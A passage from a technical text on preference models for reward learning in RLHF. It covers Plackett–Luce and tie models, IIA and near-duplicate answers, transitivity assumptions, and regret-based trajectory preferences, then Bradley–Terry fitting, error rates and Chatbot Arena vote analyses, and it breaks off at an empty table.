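*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the Plackett–Luce model as the generalisation of Bradley–Terry to several responses. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best response is chosen first with probability 0.665, and the second-best is then chosen over the worst with probability 0.731, so the correct ranking has probability 0.486. The probabilities are the same if a person forms one impression of each response, equal to its reward plus independent Gumbel noise, and sorts the responses by these impressions. Because each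 response has only one impression, the ranking can't contain a cycle, whereas three separate duels can.

People also call ties. The simplest treatment gives each option half a win, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues note is equivalent on average to tossing a coin for the winner. A fuller treatment adds a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, a person calls a tie when the two impressions differ by less than a threshold $\delta$, so that

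$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b) - \delta), \qquad P(b \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r(b) - r(a) - \delta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model instead gives a tie its own weight, $\nu\sqrt{w(a)w(b)}$, alongside the weights $w(a)$ and $w(b)$ for the two wins.

Ties can safely be dropped under Davidson's model, because the remaining choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping them exaggerates the reward gap, because ties happen most often when the options are close. For example, with a reward gap of 1 and $\delta = 0.5$, the better option wins 62% of the time, loses 18% and ties 20%. Its win rate would be 73% if the person had to choose, but it is 77% if ties are dropped and 72% if each tie counts as half a win.

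### Near-duplicates

Luce's axiom implies that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this property in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example began with a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. He then added a third option, the same symphony under a different conductor.

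Suppose a listener picks the Debussy 60% of the time against either Beethoven recording, and has no preference between the conductors. The three weights are then 1.5, 1 and 1, and the axiom gives the Debussy a 43% chance when all three recordings are on offer. But adding a second Beethoven recording shouldn't make the listener less likely to choose the Debussy. It is more sensible to predict that the Debussy keeps its 60% and the two Beethoven recordings split the remaining 40%.

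The mistake comes from the random utility derivation above, which assumes that the options' noise terms are independent of each other. But a listener in the mood for Beethoven will be in the mood for both recordings, so the recordings' noise terms rise and fall together.

This problem is hard to avoid with language models, since almost any answer can be reworded in many ways. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, found that the flaw is mild when people compare two answers at a time but serious with longer lists. In their experiments, GPT-3.5's answers tended to be concise and GPT-4's more informative. The reward model correctly scored GPT-4 higher when each query had one answer from each model and a large majority preferred GPT-4's. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per query, it scored GPT-3.5 higher, even when a large majority still preferred GPT-4's answers.

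Vote-splitting explains the reversal. If 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and choose evenly among its three answers, each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The ranking is wrong whenever the majority for GPT-4 is below 75%.

Showing only pairs leaves part of the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that adding near-duplicates to the set of candidate answers can change the rewards that a Bradley–Terry fit gives to individual answers. With enough data, this can happen only when no single reward makes the Bradley–Terry model fit the choices exactly. The concern comes from voting theory. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. A good voting rule shouldn't change its outcome when a clone enters.

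### From a fixed link to no assumptions

If Bradley–Terry is too strict, a learner can make a weaker assumption. The table lists the common assumptions from strongest to weakest. The three transitivity conditions apply whenever $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$ are both at least one half. The last column gives the values of $P(a \succ c)$ that each assumption allows if $P(a \succ b) = 0.8$ and $P(b \succ c) = 0.6$.

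| Assumption | Condition | Allowed $P(a \succ c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | log-odds equal $r(a) - r(b)$ | 0.857 only |
| Some fixed link | $P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, $\sigma$ strictly increasing | above 0.8 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | $P(a \succ c) \ge \max\{P(a \succ b), P(b \succ c)\}$ | 0.8 or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | $P(a \succ c) \ge \min\{P(a \succ b), P(b \succ c)\}$ | 0.6 or more |
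| Weak stochastic transitivity | $P(a \succ c) \ge 1/2$ | 0.5 or more |
| Condorcet winner | one option beats every other | above 0.5 |
| Arbitrary preference matrix | $P(b \succ a) = 1 - P(a \succ b)$ | anything |

Each assumption implies the ones below it, provided no preference probability is exactly 1/2. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) gives almost the same chain, with Thurstone's model beside Bradley–Terry at the top. If $P(a \succ c)$ is 0.7, the preferences are moderately but not strongly transitive, and no latent reward can produce them under any link function.

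With three options, strong transitivity and a fixed link differ only in the borderline case of exactly 0.8. Four options separate them clearly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give this preference matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 & 0.875 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.875 & 1 \\ 0.125 & 0.125 & 0.5 & 0.625 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.375 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

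The matrix is strongly transitive, since each option does at least as well as the next one against every opponent. Suppose some link and some rewards produced it. Option 1 beats option 2 more often (0.75) than option 3 beats option 4 (0.625), so $r_1 - r_2 > r_3 - r_4$. Adding $r_2 - r_3$ to both sides gives $r_1 - r_3 > r_2 - r_4$, so option 1 should beat option 3 at least as often as option 2 beats option 4. But option 1 beats option 3 with probability 0.875, while option 2 beats option 4 with probability 1, so no link and rewards can produce this matrix.

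Preferences like these can be ordinary. Shah and colleagues imagine four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort. A single number per car can't describe both considerations.

Preferences can also form cycles even if every individual is consistent. In another of their examples, two fifths of people rank three options 1, 2, 3, another two fifths rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining fifth rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 1 then beats option 2 with probability 0.6, option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.8, and option 3 beats option 1 with probability 0.6. There is no Condorcet winner, and even weak transitivity fails. Adding a fourth option that everyone ranks first creates a Condorcet winner, even though the other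 three still form a cycle.

The biggest practical difference in the table is between strong and moderate transitivity. Suppose a learner sees one duel for each pair of $K$ options and wants to estimate the whole preference matrix. Shah and colleagues proved that under strong transitivity, the best achievable average squared error per entry shrinks roughly as $1/K$, almost as if the learner knew the link. Under moderate transitivity the error need not shrink at all, because a fixed share of the entries can take any value between one half and one, whatever the other entries are. Finding a good option is much easier than estimating the whole matrix, and several of the bandit algorithms that Busa-Fekete and colleagues survey assume only that a Condorcet winner exists.

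Other algorithms also assume the *stochastic triangle inequality*. If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, the margin of $P(a \succ c)$ over one half can't exceed the sum of the margins of $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$. This sets an upper limit on $P(a \succ c)$, while transitivity sets a lower one. In the table's example the upper limit is 0.9. The linear link gives exactly 0.9, and Bradley–Terry gives a lower probability.

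### Choosing between trajectories

With trajectories, there is also the question of which quantity people compare. Most work follows Christiano and colleagues in assuming that people compare total reward, so that

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\Big(\sum_h r(s_h, a_h) - \sum_h r(s'_h, a'_h)\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that total reward is a poor description of how people judge short clips. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the first clip ends before its crash can be counted, so the first clip has the higher total.

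They suggest that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the same quantity for the best action. The regret of a clip is

$$\mathrm{reg}(\tau) = \sum_h \big[V^*(s_h) - Q^*(s_h, a_h)\big],$$

and the choice probability is $\sigma(\mathrm{reg}(\tau') - \mathrm{reg}(\tau))$. (This regret belongs to a single clip, and isn't the regret that a bandit learner accumulates over $T$ rounds.)

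Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of $-2$, so under the total-reward model, people pick each clip 50% of the time. But the first clip has zero regret, while the second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Under the regret model, people pick the first clip 98% of the time.

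The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and transitions are not random. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions when each answer counts as a single action, so the choice of model hardly affects ordinary chatbot training. It matters for clips from the middle of a task and for tasks involving luck. For example, judged by total reward, buying a winning lottery ticket is better than not buying one, but someone judging by regret would still consider the purchase a mistake.

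The models also differ in what the learner can recover. Adding 2 points per step to the robot's reward makes it gain 1 point per step instead of losing 1. The total rewards of equally long clips all rise by the same amount, so every choice probability stays the same under the total-reward model. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. If every trajectory has the same length $H$, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's value, so the best policy doesn't change.

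Random outcomes create another problem if choices have no noise. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one either loses 10 or wins a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. With either prize, people who always choose the clip with the higher total reward prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their choices can't reveal which action is better. People who judge by regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, choices based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, because a clip is unbeaten exactly when it contains only optimal actions.

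The regret model is more demanding than the total-reward model because people have to recognise good play and the learner has to recompute $V^*$ for each reward function it considers, which Knox and colleagues did only approximately. To test the model, they collected 1,812 judgments from 50 people about clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The average prediction loss (the negative log-probability of each choice) was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for total reward, against 0.69 for a coin flip. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well, and the researchers had taught the participants the rewards beforehand. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, which includes a version of $Q$ but makes fewer assumptions than the regret model.

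If people choose by regret, a learner that assumes they choose by total reward will fit the *optimal advantage* $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ and treat it as the reward $r(s,a)$, because the two formulas have the same form with one term in place of the other. The title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) refers to this mistake. Picking the action with the highest advantage in each state is still optimal as long as the environment stays the same. But the advantage depends on how the environment responds to actions, so if a road closes on the delivery grid, a van that follows the old values can go the wrong way.

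## Fitting a reward model and what it recovers

With the exact preference probabilities, a learner could compute reward differences from the log-odds. Real datasets contain a limited number of noisy choices, so the learner has to estimate the rewards, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose that in comparison $i$ a person chose $a_i^+$ over $a_i^-$. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice the probability $\sigma(r(a_i^+) - r(a_i^-))$. If the $n$ choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

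$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\Big(1 + e^{-(r(a_i^+) - r(a_i^-))}\Big).$$

This is the loss of ordinary logistic regression, with the reward difference as the predictor. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's modeled reward is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the two are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's is 2 lower.

Now give each of $K$ options its own reward. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and $\hat p_{ab}$ the fraction that $a$ won. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

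$$\sum_b n_{ab}\,\sigma(r(a) - r(b)) = \sum_b n_{ab}\,\hat p_{ab},$$

so at the best fit, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, because the second derivative of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is always negative. Any solution of these equations is therefore a global maximum. It is unique up to an added constant if chains of compared pairs connect all the options. (For a neural network the loss is not convex in the weights, so training can end somewhere worse.)

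### When the fit is finite

The equations may have no solution. If $a$ won all three of its comparisons with $b$, a larger gap always makes the data more probable, so no finite gap is best. If $a$ had won three out of four, the best gap would be $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

L. R. Ford found the general condition in 1957, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) restates it using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. A finite fit exists, unique up to a constant, exactly when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every option can be reached from every other by following arrows. If the condition fails, some group of options never lost to the rest, and raising the whole group's rewards together never makes the data less probable.

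For example, suppose $a$ beat $b$ in three of four comparisons, $b$ beat $c$ in all four of theirs, and nobody compared $a$ with $c$. The fitted reward of $c$ then goes to minus infinity. If one person then chooses $c$ over $a$, the arrows form a loop and the fit becomes finite, with $b$ ahead of $c$ by 1.35. But that one choice also reduces the lead of $a$ over $b$ from 1.10 to 0.18.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that comparing enough pairs to connect the options therefore doesn't guarantee that a maximum likelihood estimate exists, because existence also depends on which options win. A proof in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that the same option wins every comparison in at least one pair. With $K$ options and at least $m$ comparisons of each chosen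 pair, that chance is at most $K(K-1)q^m$, where $q$ is the better option's win probability at the largest reward gap. For ten options and a largest gap of 2, sixty comparisons per pair keep it below 5%. A finite fit requires less than this, since strong connectivity doesn't require both options to win at least once in every compared pair.

Regularisation removes the problem by adding a penalty such as $\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$ to the loss. The solution is then always finite and unique, but the size of a gap depends on the penalty where the data put no limit on it. When $a$ has won three out of three comparisons, the fitted gap is 2.96 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 1.29 with $\eta = 1$. If the options fall into groups that were never compared with each other, the penalty gives every group an average reward of zero, although the data contain no evidence that the groups are equally good.

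Reward models for chatbots need some such help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, $N$ answers appear in only $N/2$ comparisons. Each answer has therefore won or lost its only comparison, and fitting a separate reward to each answer would make all the rewards infinite.

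The remedy is to compute the reward from features of the answer, so that comparing two answers also provides information about similar ones. If the reward is linear in the features, fitting it is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If some weighting of the features ranks every winner above its loser, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so the fit can still be infinite. Penalising large weights or stopping training early keeps them finite.

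### How the choice of pairs affects the error

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives *minimax* rates, which describe the lowest worst-case error any estimator can achieve over the allowed rewards. The results assume a known link, rewards in $[-B, B]$, and a list of pairs fixed before any answers are collected. For any connected graph of compared pairs, the squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the collected comparisons, is of order $K/n$. The total squared error of the $K$ rewards, after centring them at zero, depends on the graph.

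| Pairs compared | Total squared error, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Every pair | $K^2/n$ |
| Every option against one fixed option (a star) | $K^2/n$ |
| A few pairs per option, with no bottleneck (an expander) | $K^2/n$ |
| A chain: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on | between $K^3/n$ and $K^4/n$ |
| Two fully compared groups, joined by one pair | between $K^3/n$ and $K^4/n$ |

A chain does badly because errors add up along it. With 100 options of nearly equal reward and 99,000 comparisons, each of the chain's 99 links gets 1,000 comparisons, which gives the estimated reward gap between neighbours a standard error of 0.063. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of these 99 estimates, so its standard error is 0.63.

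If people instead compare every pair, each pair gets only 20 comparisons, which alone would give a standard error of 0.45. But the learner can also estimate the gap between $a$ and $b$ through each of the other 98 options. Combining these estimates with the direct comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.063 for every pair, a tenth of the standard error for the gap between the two ends of the chain.

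The arithmetic is the same as for electrical resistors, with each comparison acting as a wire of resistance 1. Links in a chain are in series, and alternative routes are in parallel. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that with many comparisons per pair, the best achievable error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues bound the error for each pair separately. With high probability, the error in the gap between $a$ and $b$ is at most of order

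$$\sqrt{R_{ab} \log K} + \frac{(\log K)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

where $R_{ab}$ is the resistance between the two options and $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap, is small when the graph has a bottleneck. The theorem needs rewards in a bounded range and $\lambda_2$ much larger than $(\log K)^2$. Ignoring constants, the second term is about 0.01 when people compare every pair in the example above and about 21 for the chain, so the theorem promises nothing for the chain. People don't need to compare every pair, though. If each pair enters the dataset at random, a probability somewhat above $\log K / K$ is enough for all the gaps to converge.

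The constants in these rates grow exponentially with $B$, and the worst-case error is unbounded if $B$ is. The rates also rely on the link function to infer preferences between options that were never compared. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that if the learner assumes only strong stochastic transitivity, a connected comparison graph may not be enough to estimate the preference matrix, even with unlimited data. Estimation fails when a large share of the options are never compared with each other. This happens in a star graph, even though that design is optimal when the link is known.

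### What a dataset says about preferences

The rates above take for granted that the choices follow a latent reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar drop that assumption and start from the data. Let $P(x, a, b)$ be the probability that a random record has prompt $x$, winner $a$ and loser $b$. The *conditional preference distribution* is

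$$\omega(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,a,b) + P(x,b,a)},$$

the fraction of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. It is the preference matrix again, but it has entries only for pairs that occur in the data, and it makes no claim about why people chose as they did.

A Bradley–Terry model can represent this distribution exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,b,a)} = \frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,b)}$$

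for every pair in the data. The reward is then $\log h$. Multiplying these odds around a loop of options must give 1, because every $h$ cancels. If the compared pairs contain no loops, the condition holds automatically as long as no pair is completely one-sided. A dataset in which each answer appears once therefore can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model, however badly the model describes people.

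Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to the way a developer builds the dataset. Suppose that for each prompt, winners come from a distribution $p_+$ and losers, independently, from a distribution $p_-$. The Bradley–Terry model then always fits, with reward

$$r(x,a) = \log \frac{p_+(a \mid x)}{p_-(a \mid x)}.$$

If three answers make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the winners and 20%, 30% and 50% of the losers, their fitted rewards are 0.92, 0 and −0.92. This applies to synthetic data in which a strong model writes every winner and a weak model writes every loser. The reward then measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, which may differ from the answer's quality.

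Conversely, whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits, some independent pair of distributions produces the same preferences, though the dataset itself need not have that form. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign, for example when the winners are edited versions of the losers. This sign is weak, because choices that follow a latent reward perfectly will also show dependence if people compare only similar answers.

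### Training as a projection

If no Bradley–Terry model fits, training still returns rewards. Pukdee and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, the expected loss equals

$$C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{a,b\}) \sim \tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(a \succ b \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big)\Big].$$

$\tilde P$ is the distribution of pairs in the data, regardless of which option wins, and $C$ and $Z > 0$ don't depend on the reward. The KL divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. The proof groups the records by pair. The average loss for each pair is the cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, which equals the constant entropy of the true probabilities plus the KL divergence. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, a *KL projection*. If some model fits exactly, the divergence is zero and training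 recovers the true probabilities on every pair that occurs in the data. Otherwise, the result depends on $\tilde P$, which sets how much the error on each pair counts.

Preferences can form a cycle when consistent raters disagree with one another, and a fitted reward model can then miss all of them. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each with probability 0.7. The odds around the cycle multiply to $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$ instead of 1, so no rewards fit these probabilities exactly. If each pair makes up a third of the data, every option wins half of its comparisons. Matching expected to actual wins then gives all three the same reward, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

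Now suppose 80% of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, and the other two pairs make up 10% each. The best-fitting rewards are 0.34 for $a$, 0 for $c$ and −0.34 for $b$.

| Pair | True probability | Balanced data | 80% $a$ against $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| $c$ over $a$ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The model ranks $a$ first, $c$ second and $b$ last, which contradicts two of the three majorities. It produces this ranking whenever $a$ and $b$ are compared more often than the other two pairs, if those two are equally common. Comparing $b$ and $c$ more often would put $b$ first, and comparing $c$ and $a$ more often would put $c$ first. People's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because the developer chose a different pair to compare more often.

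A routine test on new comparisons with the same 80% share wouldn't reveal the problem, because the lopsided model predicts 62% of choices correctly, not far below the 70% that the best possible predictor could reach. On a balanced set of pairs, it predicts 43% correctly, which is worse than chance.

Some cycles have no effect on the fitted rewards. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences from a Bradley–Terry model and added cycles in which each option's extra wins against one rival cancelled its extra losses to another. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were about as close to the original rewards as they were without the cycles. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 without cycles, and more data can't remove the difference.

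### Margin and connectivity

Even when a latent reward exists, a finite dataset leaves some error in the fit. The fitted reward still ranks a pair correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the true gap, or *margin*. From this Pukdee and colleagues derive a lower bound on accuracy, the fraction of test pairs in the right order. With high probability, it is at least

$$\Pr\big(\text{margin} \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

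for every $k > 0$. $D$ is a constant, and $C_n$ shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. $C_n$ also contains the factor $\kappa = 1/\sigma'(2B)$, which measures how flat the link gets at the largest possible reward gap. It is 9.5 for $B = 1$ and about 405 for $B = 3$.

The *connectivity* $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ measures how well the training pairs distinguish reward functions that differ on the test answers. For any two functions the model could learn, we divide their average squared disagreement about the reward gap within each training pair by the variance of their difference on the test answers, and $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is the smallest such ratio. If it is near zero, two functions can agree almost entirely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test answers. For a finite set of options, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ equals the spectral gap of the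 comparison graph up to a factor, so a chain also has low connectivity.

To test the idea on real data, they trained linear reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models on pairs from UltraFeedback, using another reward model's preferences as the correct answers.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
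|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the theory. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP and larger margins, but it also comes from the same source as the test, which alone might explain its lead. PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity. Four datasets give modest evidence that connectivity predicts accuracy. Low connectivity doesn't prove that a model will fail, because the bound covers the worst function in the class.

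### Good predictions with the wrong gaps

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. If three answers have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, a model that gives them 20, 1 and 0 ranks every pair correctly, but it makes the gap between the first two answers 19 instead of 1.

Calibration is a stricter test, but it only constrains averages over many pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are real ties, and in the other half people choose the better answer 90% of the time. If each pair lists the better answer first, or an arbitrary one when they tie, the first answer wins 70% of the time overall. A model that predicts 70% for every pair is therefore calibrated, but it puts every reward gap at 0.85, when the true gaps are 0 and 2.20.

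A model can predict the probabilities for individual pairs accurately and still make large errors in the gaps, because the link flattens at large gaps (saturation). One percentage point of probability corresponds to a change in the gap of 0.04 near 50%, but 0.70 between 98% and 99%. In general, a small error in a probability $p$ becomes an error about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large in the gap. Sun and colleagues prove a bound of this form for neural reward models and conclude that people should compare answers that are fairly close in reward. A large gap makes a pair easy to rank, as in the accuracy bound above, but it also makes the size of the gap hard to estimate.

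If the true reward is a smooth function of $d$ features, their bound goes to zero with more data, but very slowly when $d$ is large. With 4,096 features, a smoothness of 2 and no limit on how often lopsided pairs occur, halving the main term would take more than $10^{600}$ times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method converges in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with realistic amounts of data.

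### When the order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the gaps between rewards. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest reward under $\hat r$. Replacing $\hat r$ by any strictly increasing function of it doesn't change which answer is returned. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks answers as the true reward does, and that the Bradley–Terry loss is just one way to get it.

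The guarantee that agreement with annotators leads to the correct order holds only under strong conditions. In one setting of the theorem, guaranteeing even 70% correct ordering requires a model that agrees with annotators on 99.5% of comparisons. It also requires annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on essentially every pair, and human labels are much noisier than that.

As a practical alternative, they propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers, and using its log-odds as the reward. When winners and losers come independently from $p_+$ and $p_-$, in equal numbers, a perfect classifier's log-odds are $\log(p_+/p_-)$, which equals the Bradley–Terry reward. Otherwise the log-odds can differ from that reward, and the classifier will give too high a reward to an average answer that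 happened to be compared with weak ones.

In more than 12,000 runs with six base models, Sun and colleagues used the rewards to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Comparing answers to different prompts also helped, mainly when the answers to a single prompt were similar in quality. However, existing reward models labeled the comparisons, so the experiments don't show whether people could reliably compare answers to unrelated prompts.

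A learner that maximises average reward, as in the KL-regularised objective, can choose the wrong policy even when the learned reward is order-consistent. Suppose one policy always gives an answer worth 1, while another gives answers worth 0 and 2.5 equally often, for a higher average of 1.25. If the learned reward is the square root of the true one, it ranks every answer correctly, but the second policy's average falls to 0.79 and the learner chooses the first. Guarantees for policies trained on a fixed set of comparisons therefore have to control errors in the gaps between rewards as well as in their order.

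## Whether real preferences fit one score per option

Typical reward-modelling datasets contain only one comparison per answer, so they can't be used to test the Bradley–Terry model. A test needs options that people have compared many times with many others. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, has such data. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each chatbot, and these scores imply how often any chatbot should beat any other.

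### Votes between related chatbots

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked the implied odds against 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. For example, Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B met in 7,797 votes that didn't end in a tie. The larger one won 64.7%, but their results against the same opponents imply only 60.3%. The observed share has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

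To see whether this happens in general, they added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(k_{ab}\,(r(a) - r(b))\big).$$

Unrelated chatbots have $k = 1$, and each kind of relation has its own value of $k$. The best-fitting values were 1.37 for versions of the same chatbot, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other chatbots from the same lab. All three 95% intervals exclude 1. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%.

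Debreu's example of two Beethoven recordings suggests a reason. Two versions of a chatbot behave mostly alike, so a voter's tastes affect their impressions of both answers similarly, and the vote depends on the few details that differ. In Thurstone's model, if the noise in two impressions has correlation $\rho$, the noise in their difference has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. A higher correlation reduces this noise, so the same reward gap produces a more lopsided vote. If unrelated chatbots have uncorrelated noise, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

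The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues changed the analysis:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties kept, using Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
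| Each chatbot's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Newer votes, from 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

The treatment of ties makes a large difference for versions of the same chatbot, because voters call ties more often between versions (44% of votes) than between unrelated chatbots (35%). The Arena also often shows a new chatbot against its predecessor just after launch, when voters and opponents may differ from those of other weeks, and the weekly scores address this. The 2025 votes are too few to establish any one multiplier firmly, but together they depart from Bradley–Terry ($p = 0.004$).

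The Bradley–Terry model fits votes between unrelated chatbots well on average. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by shared opponents, without fitting any scores. One unit of implied log-odds corresponded to 0.99 units in direct votes between unrelated chatbots and 1.28 between versions of the same chatbot. Even with a slope near 1, the model can be wrong about individual pairs if the errors cancel out.

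Correcting for the multipliers barely changes the leaderboard. The average chatbot moves by 2.2 Elo points (a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one), and no two siblings swap places, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. Ignoring the multipliers matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 votes between the two versions are enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many the developer collects.

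These tests pool votes over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores an answer to a given prompt. Pooling alone could produce the effect. Two unrelated chatbots often win on different prompts, which moves their overall win rates closer to 50%, while siblings tend to do well on the same prompts. Votes between siblings could then look unusually decisive even if Bradley–Terry held for every prompt. Giving each chatbot a separate score for each of 20 topics didn't remove the multipliers, but pooling could still contribute because prompts also differ within a topic.

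Bakshi and colleagues tried a closer test on human comparisons of summaries, some of which paired two summaries from the same policy. These same-policy pairs had a multiplier of 1.17 in the full data but 1.02 in the training portion, and more similar summaries had lower multipliers, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call this test inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether reward models misjudge gaps between similar answers in the same way.

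### Cycles in human votes

The multipliers make some votes more decisive but never reverse a majority. Cycles would be a more serious problem, since no ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined seven preference matrices built from people's votes on chatbots, image generators and video generators. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in all seven and weak stochastic transitivity in four, but every matrix had a Condorcet winner. These are the win rates of four of the eight image generators in one of the Arena matrices:

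| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
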